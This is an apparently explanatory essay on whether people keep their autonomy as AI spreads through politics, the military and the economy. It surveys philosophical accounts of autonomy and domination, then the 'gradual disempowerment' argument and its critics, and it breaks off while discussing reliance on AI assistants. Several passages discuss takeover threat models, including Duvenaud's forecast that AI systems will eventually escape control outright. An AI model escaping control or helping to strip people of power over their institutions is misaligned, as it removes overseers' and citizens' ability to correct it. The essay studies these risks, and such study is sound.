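# Whether humans can keep their autonomy when AI is built into politics, the military and the economy

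## Autonomy, heteronomy and willing membership in a larger whole

Autonomy means self-government, from the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "rule". The term applies both to persons who act on ends and rules they can call their own and to societies that make their own laws. Heteronomy is the opposite condition, in which a person or a people lives by ends or rules that come from outside and that they have not endorsed. Philosophers have argued over both ideas for centuries, and the argument matters more in practice as governments, armed forces and companies hand decisions, or parts of decisions, to artificial intelligence (AI). A tax office may use software to pick out families for a fraud inquiry. A delivery driver may get the next job, and its price, from an app that no human dispatcher watches. Whether people subject to such decisions still govern their own lives, alone or together with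 others, depends on what self-government requires, which remains disputed.

Engineers use "autonomy" in a less demanding sense, calling a machine autonomous if it runs without outside control. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this functional autonomy. Bees and robot vacuum cleaners both have it. Human autonomy, in their sense, also includes the ability to consider whether an end is worth pursuing and to refuse to act on an impulse. When a machine gains a great deal of functional autonomy, the people around it may lose none of their own autonomy or most of it.

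### Governing one's own life

Freedom concerns what a person is able to do, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind her actions are her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) illustrates the difference with addicted smokers, who run their lives competently in general but cannot control this one habit. It also distinguishes basic autonomy, which nearly all adults have unless illness or oppression has taken it from them, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy is the kind at stake with AI, and a person does not lose it just because an advertisement once swayed her.

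Immanuel Kant gave the idea its most demanding form in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, published in 1785, where he called the autonomy of the will the supreme principle of morality and heteronomy the source of all spurious ones. In rough outline, he argued that anyone who acts for reasons must think of herself as free, and that a free will still needs a law to guide it, or its choices would be random. If that law came from a ruler, an appetite or the hope of reward, something other than the will would be in control, so the will has to give the law to itself. Once everything that depends on a particular person's wants or situation is removed from such a law, only its universal form remains. This leads to the categorical imperative, which is to act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that you could will everyone to follow. Because the capacity to give oneself such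 a law does not depend on anyone's particular circumstances, each person owes the same respect to everyone who has it.

In Kant's sense, a person can be heteronomous even when no one else is controlling them. Laitinen and Sahlgren list blind obedience to tradition and authority, coercion and manipulation as forms of heteronomy, along with acting on whims without asking whether one ought to and choosing arbitrarily.

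It is unclear which "self" makes the law. If it is the actual person, with her muddles and prejudices, it is hard to see why her verdicts should bind anybody. If it is the person as she would be if she reasoned perfectly, the lawgiver may be very unlike her, and even a believer in fixed, objective values could claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that those values are "self-imposed". Machines make this a more practical problem. Suppose a system could work out what a perfectly reasonable version of a citizen would choose. Obeying it would count as autonomy on one reading and as blind obedience on the other. Kant's hostility to borrowed judgement suggests the second, since he wanted people to do the reasoning themselves and not merely receive its results.

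Three later philosophers, Harry Frankfurt, Gerald Dworkin and John Christman, shifted the question from the moral law to a person's relation to her own desires. Frankfurt uses the idea of a second-order desire, which is a desire about a desire. A woman who wants to keep scrolling through her phone may also want to be moved by that desire, or she may want to be rid of it. For Frankfurt, she acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. Dworkin stresses that her deliberation must also be independent, so approval that somebody has manipulated her into giving does not count. Philosophers call these accounts procedural because they do not require her to want anything in particular. On such accounts, a person who reflects and then chooses a life under orders, in a convent or a regiment, can be as autonomous as anyone.

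Critics have challenged the idea of "identifying" with a desire. If it means acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, even an addict can identify with his addiction. If it means approving of the desire, people would lack autonomy over every trait they dislike in themselves, including faults for which others rightly hold them responsible. Manipulation or oppression can also shape a second-order desire as easily as a first-order one, so the second-order desire seems to need a third-order desire to validate it, and so on in a regress.

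Christman's solution is to look at how the person came to have the desire. A preference is hers, and needs no further endorsement, if it did not result from distorted reflection. He also gives weight to alienation. Nobody chooses a native language, and few people can do much about their bodies, but a person lacks autonomy over such things only if, on reflection, she feels them as a burden that constricts who she is and she cannot change them. This seems the best version of the procedural account, but anyone who wants to know whether a preference is autonomous must know something about its past, and the person who holds it may not.

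Relational accounts of autonomy began in feminist criticism of the self-sufficient individual that earlier accounts seemed to assume. Their defenders point out that people learn to deliberate from others, in a language others made, and that contempt can weaken this ability. A child who hears often enough that people like her cannot decide for themselves may come to believe it. Laitinen and Sahlgren go further and count respect from others as part of autonomy, alongside a person's capacities, self-respect and actual exercise of choice. They treat money, law, culture and information as resources that autonomy needs, not as parts of it. They also argue that people need not already be autonomous to have a claim to respect for their autonomy. Otherwise, those whose upbringing had prevented them from becoming autonomous would have no grounds for complaint.

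Social ties could be part of what autonomy is, or they could only help people develop and keep it. Runaway slaves sought freedom even though almost everyone around them denied that they could make decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that recognition by others is part of autonomy. People can also be more confident than their judgement warrants, like the brash teenager described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The claim that social ties help people to be autonomous is easier to defend and is enough for most practical purposes. If the capacity for autonomy depends on a person's surroundings, an employer or a state can change how autonomous people are by changing those surroundings, without giving them an order.

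Some relational theorists, including Marina Oshana, hold that a person living under severe constraint is not autonomous, however freely she entered it. On this view, a nun or a soldier would not be autonomous. A theorist who takes this view gives up neutrality, because she has begun to decide which lives are acceptable, and many liberals reject the view for that reason.

### Governing together

Kant drew on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had already applied the idea to politics. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau wrote that to follow appetite alone is slavery, while to obey a law one has prescribed to oneself is freedom. Citizens can therefore live under law and remain free, provided they make the law together. The obvious problem is that an outvoted citizen must obey a law he opposed. Rousseau answered that the vote had shown this citizen to be mistaken about the general will, the will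 directed at the common good. This answer is uncomfortable, and it repeats the difficulty in Kant that someone else gets to say what the dissenter really wills. Robert Paul Wolff and Joseph Raz later disagreed about whether an autonomous person can accept anyone's authority at all.

The Greek-French philosopher and economist Cornelius Castoriadis (1922–1997) argued that every society makes its own institutions, including its laws, traditions and ways of behaving. In what he called a heteronomous society, people attribute these institutions to an authority beyond themselves, such as God, their ancestors or historical necessity. In an autonomous society, people know that they made their institutions, and they openly create and change them.

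Castoriadis thought that existing representative democracies fell short of this standard, and he called them liberal oligarchies. In his criticism of the Soviet Union, he argued that the decisive social division was between those who give orders and those who carry them out, rather than between owners and workers, as orthodox Marxists held. Transferring ownership would therefore not have been enough for him. Elections would not have been enough either, because an elected government still appeals to historical necessity when it defends a policy by claiming that technical progress leaves no alternative.

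Collective autonomy in this sense is a society's capacity to make, question and change its own institutions and laws. It does not guarantee individual autonomy, since a people can openly and knowingly pass laws that oppress a minority. Collective autonomy depends more closely on individual autonomy than the other way around. Jürgen Habermas argued that laws become legitimate through the actual support of the people they affect, in a process of public deliberation. Citizens who cannot reflect competently on their own lives will not manage that process well. The philosopher Charles Mills warned that if theories of this kind simply assume that everyone already has the developed capacity to reflect and to reject, they leave out the people to whom poverty or racial domination has denied it.

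In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit added the concept of domination, which neither autonomy nor freedom quite captures. Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. A slave is dominated even if his kindly master never strikes him, seldom gives an order, and lets him spend his days much as he likes. Pettit thinks it absurd to call this slave nearly free, as a view of freedom as the absence of interference would. The master could change his mind tomorrow and no one would stop him. The slave knows this, so he watches the master's moods, flatters him, and keeps certain opinions to himself.

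A defender of non-interference can reply that only the probability of interference matters. If the master never will interfere, the slave has lost little, and if he might, the ordinary view already takes account of the risk. After all, any strong neighbour *could* knock a person down. But the neighbour would face the police and a court, while the master answers to nobody, so the slave does what he likes only by permission. That difference remains however small the risk becomes, and it matters directly to anyone who depends on a well-behaved system whose owner may change its terms. Pettit's concept does have a gap, because it applies only where there is a master. Markets constrain people without anyone directing them, a feature that Friedrich Hayek admired and Habermas distrusted.

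### Belonging

Andras Angyal (1902–1960), a Hungarian-born psychiatrist who spent most of his career in Massachusetts, saw being part of something larger as half of human nature, whereas this report has so far treated it mainly as a threat. The other half is a person's striving to master and organise the world around her, which Angyal called the trend toward increased autonomy. Her life at any moment results from both this self-determination and the influence of her surroundings, the foreign or heteronomous share. Unlike Kant, Angyal did not consider heteronomy a moral failing. He thought every life contains some and that people strive to reduce it.

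Angyal called the other half the trend toward homonomy. People also want to give themselves willingly to something they see as greater than themselves, and to find a home in it, whether it is a family, a clan, a nation, a cause or an ordered universe. He insisted that this desire was universal and not limited to religious people. Each trend depends on the other. A carpenter can't master wood by brute force and has to respect the grain. And a person with no self-reliance brings little to a loving relationship, which then tends to become helpless dependency or exploitation. Angyal used "love" for the bond between fellow members of a whole. To love someone, in his sense, is to accept that they are other than oneself, which rules out treating them as a means or trying to hold power over them.

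Angyal also described how belonging goes wrong. An anxious child may trade away mastery of his own life for protection, on the understanding that his parents will look after him as long as he does what they want and ignores his own impulses. Hanfmann, in *Angyal, Andras*, describes the adult version, which Angyal named "vicarious living." The person wipes out his genuine self and replaces it with an artificial one, built largely from other people's reactions. Angyal considered this the neurosis of his time, and it had both conformist and rebellious variants. Hanfmann also reports that people may adopt a group's norms either because they fear ostracism or because the norms express a real belonging. Guilt can show which, because real guilt, unlike the neurotic kind, comes from having betrayed somebody or something a person genuinely identifies with.

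Angyal drew on his clinical work, offered his scheme as a model and said that his illustrations proved nothing definite. He claimed only that people behave as if they belonged to a greater whole, and left open whether it exists. The concept is therefore incomplete, because a feeling of belonging is no evidence about the whole itself. A person can sincerely devote himself to a cause whose leaders regard him as raw material. Homonomy is an attitude worth having, but one still has to examine what it is directed towards.

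### Contentment and adaptation

A contented subject raises a further problem, because people adjust to what they cannot change. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour as a model of this. Philosophers now call the result an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by fitting her wants to the options she has. The standard example in the debate about autonomy is a woman who has absorbed the belief that husbands should have authority over wives, and who may calmly endorse it when asked to reflect.

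Critics of procedural accounts conclude that endorsement is not enough, and that an autonomous person must at least be able to recognise her own equal standing. Defenders answer that this lets a theorist overrule the woman about her own life in the name of her autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Serene Khader and her co-author McGill think the two camps partly talk past each other, because the critics want a concept sharp enough to express the need for liberation, while the defenders want one that takes in competing points of view, including those of the people whose autonomy is in doubt. Both aims are reasonable, which may explain why the dispute remains unsettled.

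Willing membership cannot require people to step outside all their attachments at once and inspect them, because nobody could do that. Will Kymlicka, a liberal philosopher, asks only that people reflect on their attachments piece by piece, with every practice open to individual judgement and possible rejection. This shifts attention from what a person feels to what would happen if she judged differently.

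The following two cases are invented. A violinist at the back of the second violins plays the music a committee chose, at the conductor's tempo and with the section leader's bowings. A warehouse worker walks the route that a handheld scanner gives him. In his first year he complained twice that the route didn't account for heavy items. Nobody replied, and he stopped complaining. If a visitor asks him now, he says the job is fine.

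The violinist has less discretion from minute to minute than the worker, so discretion cannot be the difference between them. She joined to make this kind of music, which only an orchestra can make. She can hear why the tempo should slow where it does, and if she disagrees she can say so in rehearsal, where the tempo sometimes changes. When she plays carelessly, she feels she has let down something of her own, whereas the worker who falls behind worries about his record. He may be deeply loyal to the people on his shift, which is clearly homonomy, but that loyalty has nothing to do with the route.

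The violinist could also lack autonomy, and the worker could have it. If her conductor could end her career with a telephone call and the country had only one orchestra, she would be in the position of Pettit's slave with a kindly master, however well she played. The worker may have looked into the routes, found them sensible and decided to spend his energy on his children. He might stay silent, or say that the job is fine, whether he agreed with the routes or had given up objecting. How his contentment arose is better evidence. It came after two complaints that went nowhere, and on Christman's account that kind of history is a reason to doubt that the contentment is autonomous. It would also help to know whether he would object if he could do so without much risk or effort and with some chance of success. Until he has that chance, his employer should not treat his silence as consent.

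### Four questions

The differences between the violinist and the worker suggest a test for arrangements that involve AI. The test is this reference's own, though it draws on the philosophers above.

1. Who sets the ends?
2. Do those answerable for a decision understand it?
3. Can they refuse it, override it or leave, at a cost they can bear?
4. Can those governed change the arrangement, and do people keep in use the skills they would need to do so?

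The question about ends comes from Kant and from the procedural accounts. A person or a public can hand over the means and keep the ends, as a passenger does with a taxi driver, but a target set for software tends to become the end unless somebody keeps asking whether it is the right one. An official who signs a refusal need not follow every calculation behind it, but she should understand it well enough to give the reasons and recognise a case in which they fail. Otherwise she is passing on a decision that somebody else, or nobody, has made.

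The question about refusal addresses Pettit's worry about unchecked power, and it applies to the people subject to a decision as well as to those who sign it. Its wording about cost is important because a person who would lose her livelihood by saying no has a right to refuse only on paper. The last question comes from Castoriadis. It has a second half because a power to change things lapses when nobody knows how to use it, even if no one has repealed it.

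Heavy dependence on a system does not by itself answer all four questions. Psychologists who study families have met a similar confusion. *The Autonomous-Relational Self* distinguishes two scales, one from autonomy to heteronomy and the other from separateness to relatedness, and argues that a person's position on one does not determine their position on the other. A recluse may be ruled by a compulsion, while a grown son who is closely bound to his parents may still make up his own mind. The article treats a self like the son's as a healthy combination of two basic needs. Self-determination theory, a school of motivation research, makes the same distinction. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy (2006)* defines heteronomy as regulation without self-endorsement, and reliance on others is not part of the definition. This research is about people, so it applies to software only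 by analogy, but the logical distinction between dependence and heteronomy holds anywhere.

A city depends completely on its waterworks, but its residents can decide through their council what the works are for, employ engineers who understand the plant and can shut it down, and replace the management if it fails them. By contrast, a traveller whom an automated check turns away at a border she meant to cross once in her life hardly depends on the system. Yet she had no say in its purpose, the officer at the desk cannot explain or override the result, and she has no vote in the country that runs it.

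Dependence matters because it can change the answers over time. It makes leaving harder and erodes skills. A hospital that buys software to read its scans may at first have radiologists who overrule it every week. If the hospital then stops training people to read scans unaided, the rule that a doctor may overrule the software can stay in force for years after the last doctor able to do so has retired.

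## The argument that people lose control once institutions no longer need them

Some AI researchers think a whole society could lose power over its institutions without anyone deciding to give it up, much as the hospital without radiologists loses power over its software. *Position*, a peer-reviewed conference paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) that first circulated in January 2025, calls this gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people those systems depended on. In this scenario, people could end up unable to govern themselves even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe imagined a sudden takeover by machines that turn on their makers.

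### What institutions have needed from people

The argument starts from the historical claim that governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them, which gave even unkind leaders a reason to do so. An employer who wants skilled staff has to offer wages and conditions they will accept. A government that depends on wage taxes does better when its citizens are healthy and employed. It also needs soldiers who will fight, officials who will carry out orders, and enough public consent to keep order without constant policing.

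David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a safety-testing team at the AI company Anthropic. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that liberal democracy spread more through competition than through moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies.

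The argument that people lose control once institutions no longer need them is too simple, because being needed is not enough to protect people. Plantation owners badly needed labour, and they got it with the whip. People have been protected when they were needed and could also withhold what others needed from them, by striking, emigrating, or refusing to enlist or pay. The argument is much more plausible when it includes this ability to withhold, which also explains why a strike can matter as much as a vote.

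The next step in the argument is that AI will offer a cheaper or better substitute for each thing institutions have needed from people. Software does the work, taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and drones and automated surveillance let a state keep order with few soldiers and police, so it depends less on the public's consent. Competition pushes institutions to adopt these substitutes. A company that keeps people in jobs that software does better will lose customers to one that doesn't. Even if all leaders would prefer to keep people in place, each might still hand over more to AI, because whoever holds back alone falls behind.

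If both claims hold, institutions come under less pressure to serve people. Much safety research aims to make AI systems aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their operators intend. Alignment in this sense would not help here, because the operators are the same companies and ministries that now have less reason to serve people.

### Economy, culture and state

Most adults live on their own wages or those of someone in their household. If AI does every job for less, they will have to live on what they own or on what the state pays them. Duvenaud expects this to feel good at first, since almost everything would get cheaper. He expects the danger to come much later, when the machine economy has grown so large that land or energy runs short and keeping people alive competes with more productive uses. He imagines a family living in luxury on one acre while the rest of society sees them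 as selfish, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people end up without even a small share of the income. He still put the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. This estimate is a personal judgement and covers more than this argument, because he thinks the most likely future is that gradual disempowerment happens in part and then AI systems escape control outright.

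A less familiar part of the argument concerns culture. Customs and ideas compete for followers, and until now a way of life that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to disappear. Once AI does the work, a society can drift towards ideas that are bad for people without its economy collapsing. Tom Davidson calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he labels "very rough", though he rejects much of Kulveit's argument. AI would also produce a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to. The legal scholar Krook expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy as people pass their decisions to AI.

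Davidson replies that people with money would still choose which culture to pay for, and that others would copy those who visibly flourish. But if AI makes most of the culture, it also helps form the preferences behind those choices. Nobody has a good way to measure which effect would be stronger, so culture is the hardest part of the argument to test.

In politics, Duvenaud expects elected leaders to rely on AI advisers as they now rely on human ones, and he thinks voters may feel better represented for a while. He expects voters who fear for their jobs to then elect candidates who promise to keep humans in charge. He thinks those candidates will break the promise because keeping it would leave the country behind its rivals. He also expects repression. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and could use AI to organise, protest would become far more disruptive, and governments would feel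 they had to restrict it. Restricting it would also be easier for them, because they would no longer need people to move about freely to get to work.

Duvenaud sees universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, as another source of conflict. People who produce things can get richer without making their neighbours poorer, but people who depend on a fixed public budget gain by arguing that somebody else deserves less of it. The government then has to judge whose way of life to fund. He concedes that recipients could also campaign together to increase the budget.

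Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Suppose a country's insurers and banks replace most of their office staff with AI. The unions lose members and dues, and the party they fund has less to spend at the next election. AI companies, now richer, can more easily get the laws they want, including ones that speed up automation. Newspapers and video channels that depend on those companies for income have little reason to object.

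People who study the economy, culture or the state often trust one of the other two to repair it, a habit that Kulveit criticises in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Each answer sounds reasonable by itself, because states can regulate economies, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture. But if AI reduces reliance on people in all three at once, each repair depends on a system that is also weakening. The feedback could also run the other way, since people who still have money and votes can use both to protect their culture. The argument therefore depends heavily on the decline beginning with work and taxes.

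### A general strike before and after

An example with invented numbers shows how a work stoppage could come to have less effect on tax revenue. A country collects 10 billion crowns a month in tax. At first, 8 billion comes from wages and 2 billion from the profits of AI companies. Thirty years later, 1 billion comes from wages and 9 billion from AI profits. In each period, the whole workforce stops work for a month without pay. The first stoppage halves the AI companies' profits, because they still need human staff and customers with wages to spend. The second cuts their profits by a tenth.

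| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly tax on wages | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Monthly tax on AI profits | 2 billion | 9 billion |
| Wage tax lost in the strike | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| AI profit tax lost in the strike | 1 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Total loss | 9 of 10 billion | 1.9 of 10 billion |
| How long a reserve of 5 billion covers the loss | about 17 days | about 79 days |

After the change, the government can wait two and a half months before it has to negotiate, instead of three weeks. By then, many strikers will have run out of savings. The table probably understates the difference because it leaves out the trains and hospitals that stop during a strike before the change but might keep running during one after it.

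This result depends on the assumption that a strike would cut AI profits by a tenth. If the technicians who run the power stations and data centres joined the strike and AI profits fell by 60 per cent, the state would lose 6.4 billion and would have to take the strikers seriously again. But the power would then belong to a few thousand technicians, whom a government could pay well or try to replace. The AI companies would gain even more power. By moving their profits abroad, they could cost the state 9 billion a month, as much as the whole workforce could have cost it thirty years earlier.

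*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a version of that last threat, in which a foreign multinational runs a country's AI, charges local firms a licence fee and books the profit abroad. If the host government leaves the profit untaxed, the AI owner uses it to buy local shares and ends up with about 70 per cent of the country's capital. A levy on digital services, which works wherever the servers are, raises 3.7 per cent of output, lifts the government's net worth from 0.9 to 2.8 times output, and limits the owner to roughly half of the capital. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they make it plausible that a state could tax AI profits with the right instrument. The levy would restore the state's income, though it would not give the strikers their leverage back.

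### States that live on oil

Several countries live on oil, which brings in public money without much work by most citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states. No country lives on AI profits yet, but *Position* (2026), a separate paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, applies the comparison and predicts that governments funded by AI capital will lose their incentive to look after citizens. The proposal is in tension with this prediction, because a successful token tax would make the state depend on AI revenue. The paper's answer is that legislatures should pass the tax while governments still have reasons to care about citizens.

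The best-known statistical support for the claim about oil comes from the political scientist Michael Ross. His *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spend freely, which reduces people's demands for a say in government, and that it also pays for stronger security forces.

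Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), finding no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals had made countries more authoritarian. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, because comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark is a poor way to learn what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and argued that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit.

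If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A state that taxes them heavily would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. A state that lets a foreign company keep them would have less money for repression, but also less for schools and pensions.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive oil revenue. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what happens when a state can do without its people's labour. The Gulf monarchies are harder for Kulveit and his co-authors to explain. These states give citizens public jobs and subsidies despite depending little on taxes from them, while the foreign workers who do most of the private sector's work have far fewer protections. Evidently a state can treat people it needs worse than people it doesn't.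 The foreign workers can't easily strike because they may lose the right to stay, which again suggests that being needed protects people only when they are able to refuse.

The Gulf states also show that citizens can live well while having little say in who rules them, much like the slave of Pettit's kindly master. People in an AI state might live this way for a long time.

### Would people let it happen?

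In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios make society far too passive. He credits Kulveit and his co-authors with bringing the economy, culture and politics into the discussion of AI catastrophe, but objects that they describe feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the decline. People in these scenarios mostly watch, whereas in history they have interpreted what was happening to them, found allies and fought back.

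English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects psychological resistance, because people often try to win back a freedom they feel is being taken from them. He expects others to defend the technology because they have grown attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their living. Opponents and defenders of AI could come into open conflict.

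Jedlička also does not expect the same outcome everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. The "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe could happen only if these differences did not matter much. Jedlička thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology exists.

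The argument's mechanism is competition, and Duvenaud's account of repression begins with mass protest. Kulveit and colleagues also briefly consider revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The history of the machine-breakers also gives little reason to expect revolt to succeed. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts, and Jedlička himself grants that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also stresses lock-in, the way early choices become hard to reverse, but this supports the argument that people lose control at least as much as it supports his own.

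These replies don't answer his best point, which is that the argument depends on people losing their leverage before they notice and resist. Nobody has shown that events will happen in that order, and a revolt is much more likely to succeed while the state still needs its workers and soldiers.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to explain how institutions could lose the ability to resist. Sahoo argues that governments keep moving money and analysts from long-term work to visible crises, until they no longer employ anyone able to challenge an AI system's recommendations. The system then continues to apply values that the public may no longer hold. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with ordinary safeguards. The loss of expertise is plausible,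 but the time estimates deserve little weight because they come from a single-author workshop paper whose simulation relies on assumed links that were not tested on any real institution.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything. They consider AI important but call it "normal" because they expect its effects to spread over decades, slowly enough for people to keep control of it with institutions much like the ones they have.

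They separate steps that news about AI tends to treat as one. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, which learns to produce text. Companies then have to build products with it, such as a code editor, and people have to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. In slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test results don't show whether a product is useful. Similarly, factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after they had redesigned their buildings and routines.

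According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulations if AI is normal in this sense, but may need entirely new institutions if it isn't. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow danger lets people see what is going wrong, and that by then they may have better AI to help them deal with it.

In *AI is not normal technology*, one critic accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. We can't infer much from a slow start about what will happen once companies have rebuilt their work around AI. Time also helps only people who keep the power to act, and everyone who knows how to do the work by hand may retire before a slow changeover ends. Slow adoption is an advantage only if a society uses the time to protect the people and skills it would need to change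 course.

### Votes, law and ownership

Pensioners do no paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This looks like good evidence that political power can outlast economic usefulness. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, relies on the same idea. It answers the fear of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

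People may also keep their property. Davidson argues that if AI replaces labour, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. He thinks this offers most people little comfort, because only a small fraction of them own much capital, and he expects power to become extremely concentrated. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would also lose control, since honest AI advisers could warn them in time. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

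Duvenaud answers, in the interview with Wiblin, that owners and rulers have lost out before. The English aristocracy held the land and the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. In the same way, a ministry's AI might serve the ministry while the minister only signs what it prepares.

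The example of kings doesn't fit gradual disempowerment well. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after his opponents invited an invasion. Both lost power to people who fought for it, which is closer to the takeover stories that gradual disempowerment was supposed to replace. The aristocracy is a better example because it lost its position more through a change in where wealth came from than through force.

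The disagreement over who ends up in power may matter less to an ordinary citizen than to Davidson. If a handful of owners and officials hold all the power, the citizen lives under domination in Pettit's sense, however generous they are. If nobody holds it, and officials follow their AI systems' recommendations because competition forces them to, her society is heteronomous in Castoriadis's sense. She can't change the arrangement in either case, although people can bargain with a group of rulers or overthrow them.

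A deeper reply to the optimists is that votes and property rights depend on people to enforce them. An election result takes effect because the losing side's officials hand over their offices and soldiers don't stop them. In February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos fled the Philippines after much of the army defected or refused to attack the crowds in Manila. Property owners likewise need courts and police who will act on their titles. If software ran the police, the payments and the prisons, whoever controlled it could ignore a vote or a court judgment without needing thousands of people to cooperate. Today, a pensioner is protected by laws that people carry out, and by workers who pay for her pension and expect one themselves.

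Losing such protection would also do more harm than it does now. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment and loses that income has no labour to sell or withhold.

This reply is strong, but it applies only where machines have taken over enforcement, and police officers, judges and soldiers still do most of that work. Votes and laws therefore have force for now, and people could use them to require that certain powers stay in human hands, but they would have to do so before those powers pass to machines.

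### How much institutions still need people

Figures for 2026 show AI spreading through companies faster than it is replacing their workers. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on responses to the same US Census question reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A firm that uses AI for one small task may count the same as one that has reorganised its work around it, so the figure measures how many firms use AI better than how much they depend on it.

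Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since they expect companies to adopt AI faster than it produces useful change. It also fits an early phase in which companies pay to reorganise before they profit from it.

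Young workers offer the clearest sign that some employers need people less. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Employers may have cut junior hiring for other reasons, and according to the paper's title, the losses are not widespread. But a profession that stops hiring beginners will have fewer experienced people later, so small job losses now could lead to a larger loss of skill.

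Governments and companies still need people. Taxes on people's incomes and payrolls bring in most of the US government's revenue, and a general strike in any rich country would do enormous damage. Kulveit and his co-authors also assume that institutions are tied closely enough to human interests for people to correct mistakes. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether that is true today. If the link is already weak for some groups, they have less to lose from AI, but also less power to stop the change.

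Two kinds of evidence would count against the argument. If most firms ran AI agents throughout their business and wages still kept their share of national income and tax revenue, that would show that AI is a poor substitute for people. If those shares fell steeply but voters without jobs still won expensive concessions that governments and AI companies had opposed, that would show that people can keep political power after their work is no longer needed. For either test to be fair, defenders of the argument would have to say in advance how far the shares must fall and how many years they would wait. Otherwise, because they predict a slow decline, they could always say it is too early to tell.

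## What reliance on AI assistants does to a person's own judgement

Citizens who want to use votes and laws to keep certain powers in human hands must be able to judge a proposal for themselves. Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people will lose this ability by handing their decisions to AI, even if every system acts in their best interests.

He assumes that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. He expects AI to become better than people at most decisions, so that anyone who insists on choosing for themselves ends up with a worse diagnosis, career or marriage. He therefore expects people to hand over more and more decisions, and institutions to come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones. He also expects people who seldom decide anything to get worse at it, until they can no longer easily take back control.

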